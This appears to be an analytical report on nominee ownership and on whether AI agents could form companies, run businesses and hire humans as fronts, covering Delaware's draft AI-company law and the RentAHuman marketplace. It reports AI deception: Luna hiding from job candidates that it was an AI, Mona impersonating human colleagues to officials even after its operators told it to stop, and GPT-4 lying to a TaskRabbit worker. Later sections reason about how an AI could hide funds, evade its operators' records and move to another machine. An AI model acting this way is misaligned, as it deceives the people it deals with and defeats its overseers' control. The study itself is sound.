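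One interview is not enough, as Stan Gorin, the other Latvian whose name appeared on many of the companies, gave reporters differing accounts. He told OCCRP that he had nothing to do with the companies and had signed nothing, though he admitted the signature looked like his. In 2013 he told Ungoed-Thomas and colleagues that he had let others use his name as a nominee director in the past.

### Leaks, court orders and witnesses

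A leak covers only the customers of the firms it came from. In late 2011 Sandalwood began passing its loans to another company, Ove Financial, which used a different Panamanian law firm. Reporters with Mossack Fonseca's files could therefore see that the network was leaving the firm, but little of what it did next. Leaked files also go out of date, and someone may have stolen them or chosen which ones to pass on. ICIJ warns users of its database that offshore companies have legitimate uses and that a listing does not imply wrongdoing.

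Leaks can still lead the authorities to better evidence. The Moscow Times (2018) relayed a report that Panama was investigating one of Roldugin's companies. *Swedbank fined $50 million by New York authorities over Panama Papers revelations* (Cota, 2026) reports that Swedbank agreed in July 2026, ten years after the Panama Papers leak, to pay $50 million to settle the last American investigation in a money laundering case. *Cyprus anti-corruption watchdog refers former president to prosecutors* (Starkman, 2026) reports that an official inquiry in Cyprus referred the former president Nicos Anastasiades to prosecutors in June 2026 for alleged abuse of power. The referral is not a finding of guilt.

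A prosecutor with a court order or subpoena can obtain a bank's complete file, not just what a leaker copied. In the Zurich case, the file showed what the bankers had read and signed before they kept Roldugin's accounts. Bank records also show whether money moved, which a contract does not. But a Swiss prosecutor cannot order a bank in Moscow to hand over its files, and the Zurich judges thought the state had almost no hope of disproving a claim of ownership in a complicated international structure. Criminal investigations can also be slow. After the Swiss financial regulator filed its complaint in May 2018, almost three and a half years passed without any significant investigation, and the court reduced the fines partly for that reason.

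Journalists can work across borders without waiting for foreign courts, but nobody has to answer them. The bankers didn't have to answer prosecutors either, and used their right to silence.

A cooperating witness can explain things that nobody wrote down, such as who "the Principal" in an email is. In 2010 Sergei Kolesnikov, who had worked for friends of Putin, wrote in an open letter that Russian businessmen, including Mordashov, made donations to the president and that 35% of the money went offshore. Six years later, the Panama Papers showed that a company linked to Mordashov had forgiven Sonnette's $6 million debt for $1. Kolesnikov could have had a grudge, and the loan could have had some other purpose, but his letter and the loan records are more persuasive together than either is alone.

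Witnesses help only if someone acts on what they say. John Christmas, an American banker who left Parex in alarm in 2004, took his concerns to the Latvian state prosecutor. Nothing happened, according to OCCRP, and Parex was still replacing nominees by fax four years later.

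## What can an AI agent do in company law without a human signature?

A company can take its instructions from an AI agent, even though investigators who follow its instructions and money expect to find a person at the end. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking its own actions, such as sending emails or paying bills. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. The shop needed no special law, because a company's owners can let software make decisions. Legal scholars have argued for more than a decade about whether the owners could then leave the company altogether.

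### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor in Florida, set out a way to do this in 2014. He used the limited liability company (LLC), an American form whose owners, called members, are not normally liable for its debts. The members can write its internal contract, the operating agreement, largely as they like. Bayern's method has four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
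2. The member signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The member transfers money and the program to the company.
4. The member resigns.

The company is a legal person that can own property and make contracts, and no member is left to overrule the program. The program itself doesn't become a legal person, because the agreement just refers to it, the way a loan contract might refer to a published interest rate. The method needs a human signature at the start but, in theory, none afterwards.

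The last step is the weakest because, under a model statute that a number of states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that an operating agreement can change this rule, since it is not on the statute's list of rules that an agreement cannot change. As a fallback, he suggested two companies that own each other, so that each has a member but no human owns either.

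Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted in 2018 that software could control a company in this way and thought it dangerous. A program cannot go to prison, so LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where human competitors risk punishment. A company would also let the program trade under a name without revealing that no human was in charge. LoPucki doubted that governments could prevent this, because they often do not know who controls the companies they register and a company can move to whichever state has the most convenient rules.

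The experiments in which American providers readily offered anonymous companies support LoPucki's point about governments. But a criminal who wants an untraceable company can already pay a straw owner a few hundred pounds, and so has little reason to rely on an untested reading of LLC law.

Critics doubt that the reading would survive in court. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who replied to Bayern in 2019, argued that it went against the purpose of the LLC statutes. An operating agreement is by definition an agreement of the members, so a judge might hold that it has no force once the company has no members, and order somebody to wind up the company. However, a court would rule only if someone brought a case, and nobody might have a reason to do so if the company pays its bills.

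A court could also pursue the person who set the company up. LLC law protects members from the company's debts but not from liability for their own acts, so someone who releases a program knowing that it will defraud people can't escape liability by resigning. The resignation might also be a sham. In the Amadea case, the judge looked at who had paid for the yacht and who used it. With a company run by a program, a judge might ask who can change the program, who pays for its computers and who can withdraw the money. A founder who kept the passwords still has control, but if the founder really gave up the passwords, it would be harder to blame them for something the program did years later.

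John Nay, founder of the compliance software firm Norm Ai, and the law professor Daniel Gervais took up the idea of leaving a company entirely to an AI agent in a 2023 essay in Science. The essay argued that several states have no law that clearly forbids this, according to *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, from a lawyer's newsletter called The Innovation Attorney, extends the claim to the statutes of every state. Even if either claim is right, a court might not uphold such a company, because a judge can reject an arrangement that no statute expressly forbids. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee, 2024) imagines AI serving as a director or manager in its own right, but only if the law first makes it a legal person.

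### Manfred and Aineko LLC

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed an Ohio company, Aineko LLC. Manfred had also obtained an employer identification number, which a US company uses for tax and usually needs to open a bank account. JBizNews repeats ClawBank's claim that nobody had directly told Manfred to do this. According to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, the developer, Justice Conder, said "to the company's knowledge" no agent had formed its own company before.

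All of this is ClawBank's own description, and ClawBank had a commercial interest, since the same announcement offered other agents the use of its tools to form companies. An agent forming a company with a tool its developer gave it for that purpose is weak evidence of independence. Records of Manfred's instructions and the Ohio filing itself would be better evidence.

JBizNews does not name anyone who signed the filing or passed an identity check. Ohio requires a signature on the papers that form an LLC, and an Ohio resident or business that agrees to receive legal documents for the company. So if the filing followed Ohio law, at least one person or business helped Manfred. A blog, Rentier Digital, reports that Conder signed as "legal guarantor" and would be liable for the company's debts. This report is plausible but unconfirmed, and an ordinary LLC filing does not include a guarantor.

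Since May 2019, the IRS has also required every applicant for a tax number, except government bodies, to name an individual as the "responsible party" and give that person's own taxpayer number. This person must control the company and its money, and the IRS does not accept a nominee. If Aineko's application followed the rules, it named a living person who was in charge, and if nobody was in charge, the application was false. The IRS issues most of these numbers automatically online, so Aineko's number does not show that any official knew about Manfred or approved of it.

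Manfred also claimed to have a bank account before the company existed. A bank needs a customer who can legally make a contract, so the account presumably belonged to a person or another company.

Other firms that sell such services are clearer about the human's part. In *Introducing /llc* (Dorje, 2026), the start-up Naïve complains that older services need a human founder "in the loop", but its own instructions begin with every founder opening a link to verify their identity. Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude* describes a founder whose "only human-touch step" was to supply a Social Security number, a driving licence and a selfie. The agent then filed the papers in Delaware and applied for the tax number without further prompts.

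Rentier Digital adds that Ohio legislators were working on a ban on legal personhood for AI, like those already in place in Idaho and Utah. Such a ban would not by itself undo what ClawBank describes, because the legal person in Ohio is Aineko LLC, not Manfred.

### Delaware's draft law

In July 2025, according to GovTech, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought an agent probably could not start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. A group she had formed was soon looking into a trial of companies run by agents (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). In July 2026, she and Nay proposed a new kind of company for this purpose, the artificial intelligence company (AIC).

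The details are in a draft bill dated 2 June, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026):

- **Member:** An AIC has exactly one member, which chooses the AI agent that manages it. During the trial, the member must itself be a Delaware company or similar body. An AIC that loses its member dissolves.
- **Capital:** The member must put in enough cash at the start and top it up when necessary. If the state set the minimum at $100,000 and an AIC owed $250,000, it would need assets of more than $350,000, including at least $100,000 in cash or something close to it.
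- **Records:** The agent must document every action in a signed record, which can be electronic.
- **Disclosure:** Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must give the member's name and contact details, the date the trial ends and an address for complaints. It must also explain that Delaware does not endorse it.
- **Limits:** An AIC cannot run a banking business. The programme lasts 30 months, and each trial up to 24.

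This is nearly the reverse of Bayern's company. Here, software may openly manage the business, but only while someone else owns it and has to keep it funded.

The draft is also narrower than its supporters suggest. Only the member can start a case in the company's name, although John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware that agents might even file lawsuits. An AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an "entity", a term that excludes individuals. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC sell to a firm but not to a shopper, and would not let it hire a person directly. Excluding individuals may be a drafting mistake, since the draft also provides for consumer complaints.

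LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that the law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not one. The draft deals with this partly by presuming that the agent and the company know any fact the agent holds or can work out, and that the agent intends the foreseeable results of its actions. Lu Zhang could truthfully say she knew nothing about the weapons flight, but an AIC in her position would have to explain why its agent had not known.

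It may be less clear which agent acted. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical household agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix an internet connection. The draft refers to one agent as the manager, but lets the member change that agent's structure and training without telling the state, as long as a summary in the operating agreement remains accurate.

### Would the liability shield work?

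The main attraction for a member is protection from the company's debts. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would provide it. Jenkins objects to the aim itself, asking why anyone would want to shield the owners of a dangerous AI.

The draft gives grounds for Lipton's doubt. An ordinary LLC already protects its owner from the company's debts. The AIC adds protection against the argument that the company or its agent was merely the member's tool, but only if the AIC had adequate capital at the time. A victim whose losses are far greater than the company's assets can argue that the company never had enough capital for such a risky business, so the protection is least certain for the largest losses. The member is also liable if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or should have known that the company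 was acting outside its stated purpose.

The Innovation Attorney adds that courts in other states might not respect the shield when one of their residents sues. It also predicts that an AIC would often have to honour a contract its agent had no authority to sign, if the other side could not have known this. That seems right, since the same happens when a human manager exceeds their authority.

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the proposal's two public advocates are the official who would run the programme and the founder of the firm building it. Delaware also has money at stake, since it collects more than $2 billion a year from companies, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to state revenues. These interests are a reason to want an independent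 assessment of the trial, though they don't make the proposal a bad one. Outsiders would find such an assessment difficult because the public would have no right to see the records participants give the regulators.

As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly, Quinn reports. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it would need three-fifths of each house because it imposes a tax. James Comer, chair of the US House oversight committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

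### Who is the beneficial owner when software is in control?

Since a beneficial owner must be a human, nobody can lawfully name an AI agent as one, even if everyone agrees it runs the company. FATF tells banks and company service providers to look for a person in three steps. They start with anyone who has a controlling ownership stake. If there is no such person, or they doubt that this person is the beneficial owner, they look for someone who controls the company by other means. If they still find no one, they identify the senior manager.

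| Company | Whom the three steps should find |
|---|---|
| An LLC that a human owns and an agent runs | The owner |
| An AIC whose member is a Delaware company | Whoever owns or controls that company |
| An LLC with no members | Anyone who can rewrite the program or take the money, or else a human manager, if there is one |

In the first case, the register would be correct even if the owner had not made a decision for months, because the owner can still dismiss the agent and keep the profits.

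The last case is the difficult one because the fallback assumes that every company has a human manager. If a bank could find nobody, it could not complete its checks, and FATF's standards would require it to refuse the account. This is a bigger practical obstacle to Bayern's company than the risk that a court might dissolve it. A company could avoid the problem by appointing a human manager who does whatever the program decides, but the bank would then have the name of someone who controlled nothing.

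The UK has no such fallback on its public register. A company with no person with significant control files a statement saying so. The company must still have at least one human director, so it cannot consist of software alone.

An AIC raises the more familiar problem that its real owner may be hidden. Its formation certificate names only the member, which during the trial is always another company or similar body, and Delaware does not publish the names of an LLC's owners. The draft requires a human contact for the regulators and a human representative for the member, but neither has to own anything. The committee that admits companies to the trial could ask who the real owner is, and it should, because the draft does not expressly require applicants to say.

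### Which steps still need a person?

| Step | What an agent can do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a US company | Prepare and submit the papers | A signature by someone with legal authority; commercial services also check founders' identities |
| Forming a UK company | The same | A human director who has verified their identity |
| Getting a US tax number | Fill in the application | A responsible party with a taxpayer number |
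| Opening a bank account | Complete most of the application | Identity checks on the human owners and on someone who manages the company |
| Notarising a document | Draft it | A signer who appears before the notary, in person or by video |

American states generally do not require a notary to form an LLC, whereas a German limited company cannot be formed without one.

Some of these requirements are easier to evade than others. Many US states do not verify the name on a formation document, so an AI agent could file a false one. A notary or a bank is more likely to notice that the named person does not exist. Since 2018, a US rule has generally required banks to identify at least one individual with significant responsibility for managing a new company customer, even if nobody owns 25% or more of it.

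Most of the checks come at the beginning, and once the account is open, an agent can do much of the daily work. Arvanaghi (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, promises customers of the financial firm Meow that agents cannot move money on their own by default. But the customer sets the payment limits, and one who wanted to leave everything to the agent could presumably set them high.

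Getting a tax number may be the most awkward step for anyone who wants many companies. Naïve suggests creating a "fleet" of them, one for each business an agent runs, but the IRS issues only one number a day for each responsible party. Someone who wanted 100 companies within a week would need at least 15 people to put their names on the applications. The IRS requires each of them to be in charge of the companies they apply for, but applicants can complete the online form without proving it.

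## Could an AI hire people to sign and appear for it?

AI agents already hire people, mostly for errands and shop work. An agent that can pay a stranger to hold up a sign in a square could in principle pay someone to sign a form or attend a meeting. But in the documented cases, people or companies set up the agents and paid the bills. There is no public evidence that an AI has hired a nominee for its own purposes.

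### RentAHuman's sign-ups, jobs posted and jobs done

The best-known marketplace is RentAHuman, which Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched on 1 February 2026. People list their skills, location and hourly rate. Once a developer connects an agent to the site, the agent can search the profiles, message someone or post a job. The worker sends back proof, such as a photo with location data, and the site then releases money it has been holding, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026).

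| Measure | Date (2026) | Number | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | Mid-February | 539,000 | The site |
| Sign-ups | March | more than 590,000 | The site |
| Jobs posted | February | more than 11,000 | WIRED |
| Public listings | 20 February | 303, with places for 12,049 workers | Outside researchers |
| Jobs done | March | more than 5,500 | Tani |
| Bookings recorded on profiles | February | 0 | An outside researcher |

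RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but many of the early ones may not have belonged to separate people. *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by Artificial Studio, which sells AI tools, summarises an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. Christopher Helm, a researcher who found the site's data unprotected, downloaded 500,000 profiles. More than 400,000 were duplicates, and two-thirds of the rest had no details filled in, which would leave about 33,000 usable profiles at most.

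The number of jobs posted also looks smaller on inspection. Semafor relayed WIRED's count of more than 11,000 job ads. When Mehta and Deshkumar requested every public listing on 20 February for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), they received 303. One listing can have places for hundreds of workers, and these 303 had 12,049 places in total. The home page was advertising "12,049 total bounties" at the time, so that figure was apparently a count of places, and WIRED's slightly earlier one may have been too.

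Tani's figure of 5,500 completed jobs is the hardest to believe. Helm found no bookings on any profile, although the site may count direct bookings separately from posted jobs, and more work could have followed in the next few weeks. But Mehta and Deshkumar found only 37 listings marked as completed, and 35 of those had no worker assigned. Whoever posts a job can close it without accepting anyone. One of the two researchers tried a listing by following an Instagram page, as it asked, and sending a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

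The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers did no better, earning nothing by his own account in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, no agent contacted him even at $5 an hour, so he began applying for jobs. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material for an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

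The site may have earned more from people seeking work than from those hiring them. *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of Y Combinator, which invested in the company, repeats Liteplo's claim of $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks. A verified account costs a worker $9.99 a month, so about 2,000 subscribers could have produced all of that revenue.

Some people do get hired. In October 2026 someone was paid $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job". Pérez Colomé (2026) reports in *Hire a human* that a Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, had posted the job.

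### Who posts the jobs?

Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from humans who run or use agents. Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, analysed 779 listings, of which 676 were labelled "human", 72 (9%) "agent" and 31 "other", but could not check whether the labels were true.

In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", yet 99 (33%) had arrived through connections meant for software, which is good reason to distrust the labels. A person can use those connections too, so this doesn't prove that an agent acted alone. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, which is more suggestive. A worker on the site still has no reliable way to know whether the employer is a person.

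### Shops that an AI runs

Andon Labs, the company behind the San Francisco shop that the agent Luna manages, provides better evidence because it is an identifiable employer that describes its own failures. Claw Times, a small news site drawing on the company's blog and NBC News, reports that Luna posted job advertisements within five minutes of starting. More than 100 people applied, and Luna interviewed about 20 of them by video call with its camera off.

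According to Claw Times, Luna did not disclose that it was an AI unless a candidate asked directly. When Andon Labs asked why, Luna replied that the information would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". The deception is fairly mild, but it is relevant to nominees because the recruits could have taken a job without learning who was giving the orders.

They did, however, have a human employer. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs employs the shop's two full-time workers and guarantees their pay. In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, adds that humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

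Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona advertised for a barista, screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona posed as an Andon Labs employee in emails to the alcohol licensing department because it reasoned that officials would reply faster to a human name. After the company told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name.

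Many Swedish services require BankID, an electronic identity tied to a particular person. Mona got an outdoor seating permit without hiring a human because the police website it used did not require BankID. Whether an AI needs to hire someone can therefore depend on where an office checks identity. The programmer Simon Willison, quoting Andon Labs in a blog post (Willison (2026)), reports that Mona's first application included a sketch of a street it had never seen, and that the police sent it back for revision. Willison objects to experiments that waste the time of people who never agreed to take part.

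### Finding recruits

Many nominees never meet their principal or learn who it is. Lu Zhang did not know who was using SP Trading, and the driver near Moscow had never heard of his own company. Their experience would have been the same if an AI had been behind either arrangement.

An agent could probably find such people easily. The listings in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample received a median of 29 applications each, though software may have sent some of them. Four listings were for someone to pose as another person. One offered a native English speaker $60 an hour to attend job interviews and daily team meetings under somebody else's profile, with "discretion and confidentiality". Another from the same poster received 72 applications. Americans have done similar work for North Korean remote workers. Mehta and Deshkumar attribute these listings to human operators.

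Human fraudsters recruit in the same way on ordinary gig work sites. The head of a property management firm told Real Estate News (2026) that fraudsters hire American freelancers to post fake rental listings, because a listing posted from abroad raises suspicion. By his account, the fraudsters don't tell the freelancers that the listings are fake, so the freelancers resemble the office manager in Auckland more than a paid accomplice.

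A human principal has an advantage over an AI agent in choosing whom to trust. An oligarch can use a cousin he has known for decades, while an AI agent has only an online profile, perhaps some references and a video call to judge a person by.

### Giving a believable account

AI models could already lie to hired people in 2023. That year, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* described a test in which GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. GPT-4 came up with this excuse, but a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, which could not browse, although people often retell the story as an AI hiring a human by itself.

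Luna's interviews are a more recent example, and the applicants had a real decision to make. Two people went on to work full-time under its management. But they were taking ordinary shop jobs, and Luna could support its story with the business's articles of incorporation, which Claw Times reports it uploaded when it advertised. A nominee takes on legal duties that may last for years, and has more reason to suspect a trap when a stranger asks for a passport.

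Nobody has published an experiment in which an AI tries to recruit fronts, and running one would be hard to justify. It might also show less than expected, because persuasion has seldom limited recruitment; Donna, for example, needed only a Facebook post. An AI's skill would matter more with a recruit who hesitates or asks questions, but the record there is mixed. Adi's ten messages put Rogers off, and an AI manager that forgets its own lateness policy could also forget what it told a nominee months earlier.

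### Paying the nominee

An agent can easily pay a worker if someone has given it money. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a law paper on agents that commit crimes through hired people, notes that on sites such as Fiverr and Upwork the user has to give the agent card details or a login. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that payments on RentAHuman run through ordinary cards and bank transfers. The site refused to offer the article's author, a lawyer, paid jobs in Iran.

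RentAHuman has also used cryptocurrency, and 13 of the 303 listings quoted their price in it. An agent with its own wallet could pay without a bank, but it would first need to get the coins. If an operator supplied them, the operator could see them leave the wallet. Otherwise the agent would have to earn or steal them.

Andon Labs's shops suggest that earning them is not easy. AP (2026) reported in May that the Stockholm café had taken more than $5,700 since mid-April and had less than $5,000 left. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report by the local news site SFGate that the other shop had no customers and was losing money fast. But running a shop is hard for people too, and an agent that sold software or translations would not have to pay rent.

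### Keeping hold of the property

An AI principal is weakest at keeping control of its nominee. A human can make his wife the nominee, enforce a trust deed in court, threaten the nominee or, if he works for an intelligence service, rely on the state. An AI has no family and can't sue because it isn't a legal person. A company it runs could sue, but somebody with authority has to instruct the lawyers, and that person might be the nominee. An AI could send threats, but it would have to hire somebody to carry them out, and then control that person too.

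The AI would be left with the promise of future fees to keep a nominee honest. Suppose it pays £300 a month and the nominee expects the job to last two years. Staying honest is then worth at most £7,200. If the company's account holds £50,000 and the nominee fears no punishment, taking the money pays better. The AI might be the only one with the online password, much as A7's staff in Russia run their companies' accounts. But if the nominee walks into a branch, the bank will believe the nominee, because it has their passport on file.

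Criminals who hide stolen money also can't go to court if a nominee robs them, but some prevent it by choosing relatives or by leaving the nominee nothing to steal. An AI could only do the latter. Emma, for example, could not have robbed her principal, because her six companies were useful only for the tax allowance. An AI would therefore find it much easier to pay someone to sign a document or appear on camera for an hour than to own a house through them.

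### Staying untraced

Human principals can keep some of their orders out of writing. Putin's associates reportedly gesture to the heavens when they discuss his money. An AI has to work through software, so its instructions to a nominee pass through a messaging service or phone system that may store them. Somebody also owns or rents the computer that runs the model, and payments leave the usual bank or wallet records. These traces add to those that any principal leaves by controlling a company.

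Mehta and Deshkumar also found patterns that suggest software posted some of the jobs: near-identical titles, bursts of listings seconds apart, and instructions to send results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer. A person would be unlikely to give a worker such an address, but a program might. More careful agents could avoid all of these patterns, so the patterns are a better guide to the agents of February 2026 than to later ones.

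If an AI is acting against its operators, the people it needs to deceive hold many of these records. Andon Labs could find Mona's emails because it ran the café. However, records help only if someone reads them in time, and Mona impersonated someone again after the company had caught the first impersonation. An agent that moved itself to another computer would escape its operators' records, but it would need someone else's machine and a way to pay for it.

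### When a person uses an AI as the recruiter

So far, researchers have observed people using agents. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of human operators using software connections to post abusive jobs in bulk, including requests for workers to open accounts in their own names.

For such a person, the agent takes over dealing with recruits, the riskiest part of the job. Emma and the driver could not name the principal, but they could describe how someone had approached them. A recruit who has only exchanged messages with software has no colleague or Facebook friend to describe. The agent can also divide a task so that no worker sees its purpose. JURIST gives the example of a stalker whose agent pays three strangers for jobs that each look harmless alone, such as noting when someone leaves a building, photographing another address and recording which car is outside a third. The organisers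 of the Bangkok arms flight used people and companies to divide up knowledge this way, and an agent could do it at far less cost.

The principal in these cases is still a human with relatives, money and perhaps a gang, and so does not have the weaknesses of an AI that owns nothing. But the principal is still exposed, because the agent's logs may contain a much fuller account of the plan than any single recruit could give. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can delete those logs, but not the copies held by the marketplace or the payment company.

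Krook worries that a crime organised like this might leave nobody responsible. The worker may not know about the crime, the law does not recognise an AI as having a guilty mind, and a user who gave a lawful instruction might not have foreseen what the agent would do. Krook proposes holding users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent.

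For company directors, the gap is smaller than Krook suggests, because a front who knowingly lies on a company form commits an offence no matter who hired her. Strict liability for workers would fall hardest on people like Emma, who knew least. Strict liability makes more sense for users, since they chose to give an agent money and access to a hiring site.

Marketplaces could also screen the jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging requests to move the conversation to another messaging service. The rules picked out 52 of the 303 listings, and the researchers judged 51 of these to be abusive. That is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the rules would work on new listings, because they wrote the rules after labelling the same listings. Their six categories of abuse also contain only 35 listings, which leaves at least 16 of the 51 unexplained. An advertiser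 who knew the rules could reword the job to avoid them. Checking the identity of whoever pays for an account would be harder to get round, although a principal could hire a front for that as well.

### When an AI acts for itself

Mehta and Deshkumar describe agents exceeding what their users wanted as "partially observed", but their evidence is thin, and they could not rule out a person behind any of the accounts. In one of their examples, an agent called Clawdia asked for a particular item to be delivered to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time, apparently without human review. Krook quotes what seems to be the same listing, which begins "My human David needs someone to meet him" and asks for a cold Pepsi, so the agent was probably running an errand for David.

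Another account, called Bubo Dangerson, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." This is the closest example in the sample of an AI hiring someone for its own benefit. But a user could have told an agent to write the post that way, or a person who wanted attention could have written it.

The Stockholm emails are stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that an agent can disobey an instruction to get past a delay. Mona used a false human identity with officials after its operators had told it not to. It was trying to obtain the café's alcohol licence, the job Andon Labs had given it, and it used its colleagues' names without hiring anyone.

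An AI that hired a front in secret would also need money its operators did not know about, somewhere to run that they did not control or watch, and a nominee who stayed loyal without the ties that hold such arrangements together between people. A single appearance would require the least of this, since the nominee could be paid and gone within a day. Keeping a company going would take months of consistent instructions, and every annual filing, bank query or unpaid fee would give the nominee another chance to ask who was in charge.
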